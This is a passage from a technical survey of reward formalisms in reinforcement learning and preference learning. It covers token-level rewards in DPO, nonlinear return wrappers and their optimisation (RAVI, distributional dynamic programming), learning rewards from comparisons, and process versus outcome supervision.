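Φ(next text) − Φ(current text)

to each token's reward. Without discounting, everything cancels along the answer except −Φ(prompt). The policy does not affect which prompts arrive, so every policy's value changes by the same constant and the ranking stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues use this fact to reinterpret direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate scoring model. They show that DPO implicitly assigns a reward to each token, and that such token rewards can reproduce any preferences between answers that come from adding up rewards over tokens.

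The paper illustrates this with a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The token rewards from a 2.8-billion-parameter model picked out both errors and changed little elsewhere. The paper describes this evidence as qualitative, and a few examples cannot show how reliably training on whole answers attributes errors to the right tokens.

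Other work soon used the same formulation. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also treats the text so far as the state and gives each token a reward, while *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a maximum length and keeps the state fixed after the end token. *2D-DPO* (2024) builds its training objective on Rafailov and colleagues' equations. The condition in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* for splitting a score into single-step rewards qualifies this formulation. The complete text always distinguishes one opening segment from another, but a model's compressed representation of it may not.

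The score for an answer is a Markov reward, but the training objective usually also rewards the model for keeping its choices random and staying close to a reference model. FTR cannot express this full objective. Suppose a prompt has two possible one-token answers with equal scores, and the reference model gives each a probability of 1/2. The bonus for randomness makes choosing each answer with probability 1/2 the only best policy. Because the model chooses only once, the expected value of any function of trajectories is linear in the probability of the first answer. A linear function cannot have its only maximum at 1/2, so FTR cannot express this ranking. Subramani and colleagues call such objectives "regularised RL" and prove the same result with their own example.

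### Storing history in the state or in the return

The injective return from the equivalence proof stores the same history in its digits. To encode every possible sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the return would need a discount below 1/50,000, and each token would take up about 15.6 bits. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for three tokens. An answer of 100 tokens would take about 195 bytes, the same as an efficient code for the text itself, so storing the history in the return saves no space.

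When the state carries the history, the agent can read it before each action, whereas the wrapper receives the return only after the run is over. For the objective "the first two actions differ", a stationary policy that sees the history can therefore score 1, while one that sees only the single environment state can score at most 1/2, however many digits the return has.

Including history in the state also lets the designer use an ordinary discount and an ordinary score, because she no longer has to identify the run from its reward. However, this makes the environment far larger and works only if the run ends. The injective return keeps the original environment and works for infinite runs, but it requires unlimited precision.

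Giving the policy memory and adding memory to the state overlap when the agent can see its running total of reward, as in Lazzati and Metelli's work on imitation. If each possible history gives a different total, a state that includes the total also encodes the history.

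## Which of these objectives can be optimised or learned from feedback?

INMR, IMORL and FTR can express the same policy orderings, but how a designer writes an objective can make a good policy much harder to find. For example, the return for action b at a discount of 0.99 is easy to optimise when written as a Markov reward. If the designer instead writes it as a wrapper around an injective return, every run keeps the same value, but the usual algorithms no longer work. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms in their comparison is tractable to optimise in general.

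### Why ordinary rewards are easy to optimise

Dynamic programming solves a long decision problem by reusing the solutions to shorter ones. For a Markov reward, let V(s) be the highest expected return that the agent can get from state s onwards. V satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over next states s′. Any action that achieves the maximum is optimal in s.

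The equation needs only the current state because the return splits into a past part and a future part. If the agent has earned G_past by step t, the whole run has a return of G_past + γᵗG_future. G_past and γᵗ are the same for every possible future, and γᵗ is positive, so neither affects which future is best.

Value iteration starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side, and uses the result as its next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce it to less than 1% of its starting value. With 20 states and 3 actions, a round evaluates 60 combinations of state and action, even though there are over 3 billion deterministic policies.

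### Why an inner wrapper breaks the recursion

With a wrapper, the agent's objective depends on h(G_past + γᵗG_future), so the past can change which future is best. In the earlier square-root example, a certain 5 was better for an agent that had earned nothing, but a gamble was better for one that had earned 100.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example with two rewards, where the wrapper multiplies the two returns. The example ignores discounting. The agent can choose a future worth (1, 1) or one worth (10, 0). If it has earned nothing so far, the products are 1 and 0, so the balanced future is better. If it has already earned (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the unbalanced future is much better. The agent is in the same state both times, so a policy that depends only on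 the state can't make the best choice in both cases.

A few wrappers avoid the problem. If h is exponential and there is no discounting, h(G_past + G_future) is the product of h(G_past) and h(G_future), so the past multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number and leaves their ranking unchanged. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 proof by Marthe and colleagues that, for finite, undiscounted runs, straight-line and exponential wrappers are the only ones that dynamic programming can optimise using the environment's states alone.

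### Adding the running total to the state

The standard repair is to let the agent see what it has earned so far and how many steps remain. Let c be the discounted reward so far (a list of k numbers if there are k rewards), T the length of the run and t the number of steps left. Peng and colleagues prove that the best achievable value satisfies

V(s, c, 0) = h(c),

V(s, c, t) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, c + γᵀ⁻ᵗR(s, a), t−1).

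The wrapper now appears only at the end of the run, when the total is complete. The clock matters partly because the same reward adds less to a discounted total the later it comes.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three steps left. It can give a ride where it is, earning 1 for that neighbourhood, or spend a step driving to the other one. There is no discounting. If the score is the product of the two totals, the recursion gives these values, among others:

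| Steps left | Location | Rides so far (A, B) | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (2, 0) | either | 0 |
| 1 | B | (1, 0) | give a ride | 1 |
| 2 | B | (0, 0) | either | 0 |
| 2 | A | (1, 0) | drive to B | 1 |
| 3 | A | (0, 0) | give a ride | 1 |

The best plan is to give a ride in A, drive to B, then give a ride in B. This requires the taxi to take different actions in A at different times, which a stationary policy can only do by chance. A stationary policy that gives a ride in A with probability q and always gives rides in B succeeds with probability q(1−q), which is at most 1/4.

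The repair finds the best policy that can see the running total and the clock, which may be far better than any stationary policy. If the agent can't see the total, the recursion doesn't find the best stationary policy, but the designer can still use it to compare two stationary policies. Replacing the maximum with an average over each policy's own action probabilities gives E[h(G)] for that policy.

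Outer wrappers need another method, because the value of one run depends on what happens in the others. *AETDICE* (2026) gives a two-step example in which the score is the logarithm of the product of two returns. Returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) for the three actions fit the values the paper reports. With the logarithm inside the average, the second action is best, with a score of log 16. With the logarithm outside, the best policy chooses the first and third actions with equal probability, which gives average returns of (5, 5) and a score of log 25. Either action alone scores only log 9, so an algorithm has to consider the whole policy at once.

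### How long does the repaired recursion take?

With discounting, the running total can take a huge number of different values. Peng and colleagues therefore round each total down to a multiple of some small number α. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), runs the recursion on the rounded totals, in time proportional to

|S|² |A| (T/α)ᵏ,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and k is the number of rewards.

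To guarantee a good policy, they assume that h is uniformly continuous: for any tolerance ε, there is a distance δ such that totals closer together than δ always have values within ε of each other. Setting α = δ/(Tk) then yields a policy within ε of the best, and the running time is proportional to

|S|² |A| (kT²/δ)ᵏ.

This grows polynomially with the number of states but exponentially with the number of rewards, k, so the result is useful when k is small and fixed. For one of the fairness measures, the sum of ln(1 + total) over the rewards, the last factor is at most (k²T²/ε)ᵏ. With T = 100 steps and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, this bound is 1.6 × 10¹¹ for two rewards and 7.3 × 10¹⁷ for three.

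*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) described exact optimisation of the geometric mean of several returns as intractable, and left open what approximation an algorithm could guarantee. Peng and colleagues give such a guarantee for smooth wrappers. Their algorithm, RAVI, requires the transition probabilities, but they also describe a version that learns these by exploring, with complexity that is again exponential only in the number of rewards.

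In practice, much coarser rounding can work. Peng and colleagues tested RAVI with α = 1 on a 15 × 15 taxi grid, using 100-step runs and two to five queues of passengers, each queue with its own reward. For the geometric mean of the returns, RAVI scored 7.6 with two queues, and the best of four other methods scored 6.4. With five queues, the scores were 2.3 and 1.2. When the score was the smallest return, RAVI scored 3.0 with two queues, while a method that switches between policies at fixed intervals scored 4.1. An exactly optimal policy could not score lower than another method's, so this result must come from the approximation or the experimental set-up, not from the recursion.

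### Keeping the whole distribution of returns

Ávila Pires and colleagues take a different approach, called distributional dynamic programming. Their algorithm stores the full probability distribution of future returns for each state, where value iteration stores only the average. It also adds a running total to the state, which they call the stock. The stock starts at a number chosen by the designer, and after a reward r it changes from c to

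(c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. At any step t, the stock plus the future return equals the sum of the initial stock and the whole run's return, divided by γᵗ. So as long as the factor γᵗ doesn't change its preferences, the agent can choose actions based on the stock plus the future return, without tracking t. Bäuerle and Ott introduced this technique in 2011 for a particular risk measure.

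Ávila Pires and colleagues work out which objectives the method can optimise. For an objective of the form E[h(G)], they require two conditions:

- **Scaling.** There is a positive number λ, no greater than 1, such that h(γx) = λh(x) + (1−λ)h(0) for every x. Shrinking all returns by γ then leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.
- **Limited steepness.** h is Lipschitz. They use this condition only for infinite discounted runs.

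The method needs neither condition when runs have limited length and rewards are not discounted, so in that case it can optimise E[h(G)] for any h. The designer can set a target through the initial stock. For example, if the initial stock is −3, then stock plus return is 0 when the agent earns exactly 3.

| Objective | Runs of limited length | Infinite discounted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | yes | yes |
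| Smallest average distance from a target | yes | yes |
| Highest average return over the worst share of runs | yes | yes |
| Highest probability of exceeding a target | yes | no guarantee |
| Smallest average squared distance from a target | yes | no guarantee |
| Highest probability of exceeding a target by a fixed margin | only without discounting | no guarantee |

The third objective is the conditional value-at-risk, which Bäuerle and Ott studied. For the worst half of runs, a certain return of 5 scores 5, and an even gamble on 11 or 0 scores 0. The designer can optimise this objective by searching over initial stocks and using min(x, 0) as the wrapper for each, even though the objective isn't an average of one fixed function of the return.

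The cautious wrapper G − G²/8 fails the scaling condition because multiplying G by γ multiplies the first term by γ but the second by γ². The method is therefore guaranteed to optimise this wrapper only for undiscounted runs of limited length.

The steepness condition rules out failures such as postponing a reward forever. In the start state, one action gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent there, and the other gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The score is 1 if the return is positive and 0 otherwise. Waiting one more step never lowers the score if the agent collects the reward later, so an algorithm that assumes good behaviour from the next step onwards may choose to wait at every step and never collect it. If the score were an ordinary discounted reward, each delay would lower it.

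Ávila Pires and colleagues also built a learning agent on these ideas and tested it in small grid worlds and the Atari game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could aim for different final scores depending on its initial stock.

### Do these methods work with an injective return?

Dynamic programming with the repaired recursion is fast only if many histories share a running total. In the earlier task of playing b an even number of times in 20 steps, the total takes only 21 different values if b earns 1, a earns 0 and there is no discounting. However, the equivalence proof requires an injective return, which gives every history a different total, so the same task would have about a million values.

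The effect on the guarantees depends on the task. Here are three earlier examples, each with an injective return and the wrapper that expresses it:

| Task | Uniformly continuous (Peng and colleagues) | Scaling (Ávila Pires and colleagues) | Lipschitz (Ávila Pires and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first two actions differ | yes | no | yes |
| Return for b at a discount of 0.99 | yes, but extremely steep | yes | no |
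| Never leave | no | yes | no |

For "the first two actions differ", the wrapper at γ = 1/3 never needs a slope above 6. Only two steps matter, so Peng and colleagues' formula gives about 240 grid points for a tolerance of 0.1, which is easy. But the scaling condition fails. Playing b twice and then a forever has a return of 4/3 and fails the task. Multiplying this return by 1/3 gives 4/9, the return for a, b, b and then a forever, which succeeds. Multiplying by γ moves every action one step later, and this task depends on exactly when the actions happen. (Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that recording γᵗ separately would remove the scaling condition.)

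The return for b at a discount of 0.99 passes the scaling test, because delaying every action by one step multiplies the return by 0.99. But the wrapper is so steep that Peng and colleagues' guarantee would require more than 10²¹⁶ grid points for an accuracy of 1% of the range. If the designer writes the objective as an ordinary reward, the Bellman equation solves the same problem with one number per state.

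For "never leave", no grid can make the rounding error small at the wrapper's jump, and neither guarantee applies to infinite runs.

Peng and colleagues' other assumption, a small number of rewards, holds because an injective construction uses only one. But combining many rewards into one doesn't make the problem any easier. Replacing five rewards with an injective one reduces k from 5 to 1, but the wrapper then has to decode the run, which requires a much finer grid.

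### Learning an objective from comparisons

A designer who can't write down her objective may still recognise good behaviour when she sees it. Like the training of language models from human feedback, preference-based reinforcement learning fits a score u for each run to people's comparisons of pairs of runs. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂ with probability

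1 / (1 + exp(u(ξ₂) − u(ξ₁))).

If u(ξ₁) is higher by 1, the person chooses ξ₁ about 73% of the time.

The comparisons don't require a Markov reward, because u could be any function of the trajectory. But Subramani and colleagues point out that many reward-learning methods use a model that assigns a number to each transition. The score of a trajectory is the sum of these numbers, so the designer has assumed MR before collecting any data.

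Suppose each run consists of two actions, each either a or b, and people's true scores are 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they are the same. The data contain many comparisons among the runs aa, ab and ba, but none involving bb. A model that adds up a reward for each step can fit these data perfectly by assigning 0 to a and 1 to b at both steps. It then predicts a score of 2 for bb, so an agent trained on this model will always play b twice, which people dislike as much as aa.

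Collecting comparisons with bb would reveal the mistake, but the model still could not learn the right answer, for the same reason that no Markov reward can express "exclusive or". If every pair has the same amount of data, the best fit gives all four runs the same score, so the model learns nothing about the task, however much data it has.

A model that scores whole runs can represent the true preferences, but nothing determines its score for bb until someone compares bb with another run. Assuming that each step has its own reward lets a learner generalise from the parts of a run to new combinations of them, which is very useful when the assumption is true.

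### Feedback on steps or on whole runs?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show how useful it can be for an objective to be a sum of step rewards. They compare process supervision, which gives the learner a reward for each step, with outcome supervision, which gives only the total for the run. The comparison matters for training language models to reason, because labelling every step of an argument is expensive. They consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded runs, and fit step rewards by choosing those whose sums come closest to the recorded totals.

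One might expect this to require data on nearly every run that a new policy could produce. Jia and colleagues prove that it is enough to have data on the individual steps. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state at some step and how often the recorded runs do. If totals lie between 0 and 1, the error in the policy's estimated value is at most proportional to

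H^(3/2) √(C log N / n),

where H is the number of steps, n the number of runs and N the number of reward functions under consideration. (The full bound also depends on how certain the designer wants to be.) They conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, apart from factors that are polynomial in H, and extend the result to comparisons of runs.

In the two-action example, if the recorded runs are aa, ab and ba in equal numbers, b appears at each step in a third of them. C is therefore only 3 for the policy that always plays b, even though the run bb never appears. If scores were sums of step rewards, the theorem would guarantee an accurate estimate for bb, given enough runs. The coverage condition holds here, but the scores are not such sums, so the estimate is 2 when the true value is 0.

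Jia and colleagues also consider learners that can generate new runs and check their outcomes. Such a learner can make its own step rewards from the advantage of each action. The advantage is how much better an action is than the average of some policy's actions. They prove that rewards based on any policy's advantages give the right optimal behaviour, while the expected total reward after each action, another common choice, can lead to worse results.

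In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) measure more exactly how much data is needed when step rewards are missing. When the objective is a sum of step rewards between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs a number of runs proportional to H⁴C/ε² to come within ε of the best policy, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm can do better in general, even with only two actions and no randomness in the environment. Doubling the run length H therefore multiplies the data requirement by about 16. The dependence on H is the same whether the feedback consists of numerical labels or comparisons of runs.

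Some objectives that are not sums can be much harder to learn. Ren and Xie consider an "all-success" objective, where each step either succeeds or fails and the run scores 1 only if every step succeeds. Any learner that sees only the final scores may need a number of runs proportional to 2ᴴ, even if the data cover every step well.

Suppose that one of two actions is right at each of 30 steps, that a run scores 1 only if every action is right, and that the recorded runs chose actions at random. Only about one run in a billion scores 1, so in a dataset of a million runs, almost certainly all of them score 0. With step labels, a single run would be enough, because a failure at any step shows that the other action was right.

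This objective is easy to express because it is a threshold function of the number of successful steps. It is also easy to optimise once the designer knows which steps succeed, since the agent only has to remember whether it has already failed. But it is hard to learn from final scores.

Ren and Xie then look for cases between these extremes. They define two coefficients that measure how much information about step rewards is lost, one for when the objective combines the rewards into a single score and one for when a generalised Bellman update uses them. If both coefficients are moderate and some further assumptions hold, the amount of data needed is again polynomial in H. So a nonlinear objective isn't necessarily hard to learn from outcomes, but the designer has to check how much can be inferred about the steps from the outcomes.

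### From preferences to utilities to rewards

People can't always say which of two trajectories is better. *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli) therefore starts with a preference relation that may leave some pairs of trajectories incomparable. It represents this relation by giving each trajectory several numerical utilities. One trajectory is at least as good as another exactly when each of its utilities is at least as high as the other's. For example, trajectories with utilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) are incomparable.

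Drago and colleagues show that the smallest number of utilities a designer needs equals the "order dimension" of the preferences, a quantity from the theory of partial orders. Constructing a set of utilities this small is NP-hard, and under standard assumptions no efficient algorithm can guarantee a number reasonably close to the smallest. They offer an efficient method that uses as many utilities as there are trajectories in the largest set where no two are comparable, which may be more than necessary.

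"Efficient" here means polynomial in the number of trajectories. With 4 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, there can be up to 12¹⁰ trajectories, or about 62 billion, so a practical method would have to work from a small sample of them.

Even a complete ranking of trajectories doesn't determine how to rank policies. In one of Drago and colleagues' examples, τ₁ is better than τ₂, which is better than τ₃. One policy produces τ₁ and τ₂ with probability 0.5 each, and another produces τ₁ with probability 0.8 and τ₃ with probability 0.2. If the utilities are 4, 2 and 0, the second policy has the higher expected utility, 3.2 to 3. If they are 4, 2 and −2, the first does, 3 to 2.8. Both sets of utilities fit the same ranking of trajectories. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this ambiguity by treating how often people choose one trajectory over another as evidence of how much better it is, but Drago and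 colleagues deliberately don't make that assumption.

They also give a safe but incomplete way to compare policies. When the trajectories are completely ranked without ties, one policy is at least as good as another under every compatible utility exactly when, for every n, it is at least as likely to produce one of the n best trajectories. In the example, the second policy is more likely to produce the best trajectory, but the first is more likely to produce one of the best two, so neither is better under every compatible utility.

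*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) also keeps several objectives when learning from preferences. It proves that, for a suitable range of weightings, any policy that is best under the learned objectives is approximately Pareto optimal under the true ones. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The guarantee weakens as the errors in the learned model grow.

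### How much does the wrong formalism cost?

Drago and colleagues' last step is to approximate the utility of a whole trajectory with a Markov reward. They fix the best trajectory at 1 and the worst at 0, require a minimum gap between neighbours in the ranking, and then choose the utilities and step rewards together so that the sums of rewards come as close as possible to the utilities. For a complete ranking, this means minimising

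η = Σ (u(τ) − û(τ))²,

where u is the utility, û is the sum of step rewards and the sum runs over all trajectories. If η = 0, a Markov reward represents the preferences exactly. Otherwise, they prove that the loss from using the reward instead of the utility is at most 2√η.

This method needs care for two reasons. First, it sets the gaps between utilities to fit the rewards, but only the person knows how large those gaps should be. As shown above, different gaps can reverse the ranking of two policies. Second, the bound can be far too loose because it adds up errors over all trajectories. If û is wrong by 0.01 on each of 62 billion trajectories, the bound is about 5,000, although no policy can lose more than 1.

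The largest error on any single trajectory is more informative. If it is e, replacing u with û changes each policy's value by at most e, so a policy that is best under û is within 2e of the best value under u. If e is 0.01, the loss is at most 0.02, however many trajectories there are.

In the two-action example, the best step rewards give every run a score of 1/2, so e = 1/2 and the loss is at most 1. The loss can reach 1 because the agent may play aa when all runs have the same score. A wrong assumption about the formalism can therefore cause anything from almost no loss to the maximum loss, depending on how far the true objective is from a sum of step rewards on the runs that matter.

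In simulations, Peng and colleagues compared RAVI with other methods. One of these learned to maximise an equally weighted sum of the rewards, even though they judged it by a nonlinear score.

| Environment and score | Weighted sum | RAVI |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi with two queues, geometric mean | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Taxi with two queues, score close to a plain average | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Scavenger hunt, steep penalty for damage above a threshold | 1.2 | 3.4 |

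In the first case, the weighted sum gives the taxi no reason to serve both queues, and neglecting one makes the geometric mean zero. In the second, the score is nearly linear and the weighted sum achieves about 81% of RAVI's result. Part of the difference may come from the algorithms, since RAVI starts with a model of the environment and the other method learns by trial and error. The researchers also wrote the scores, so the figures don't measure how far real people's preferences depart from a sum of step rewards.
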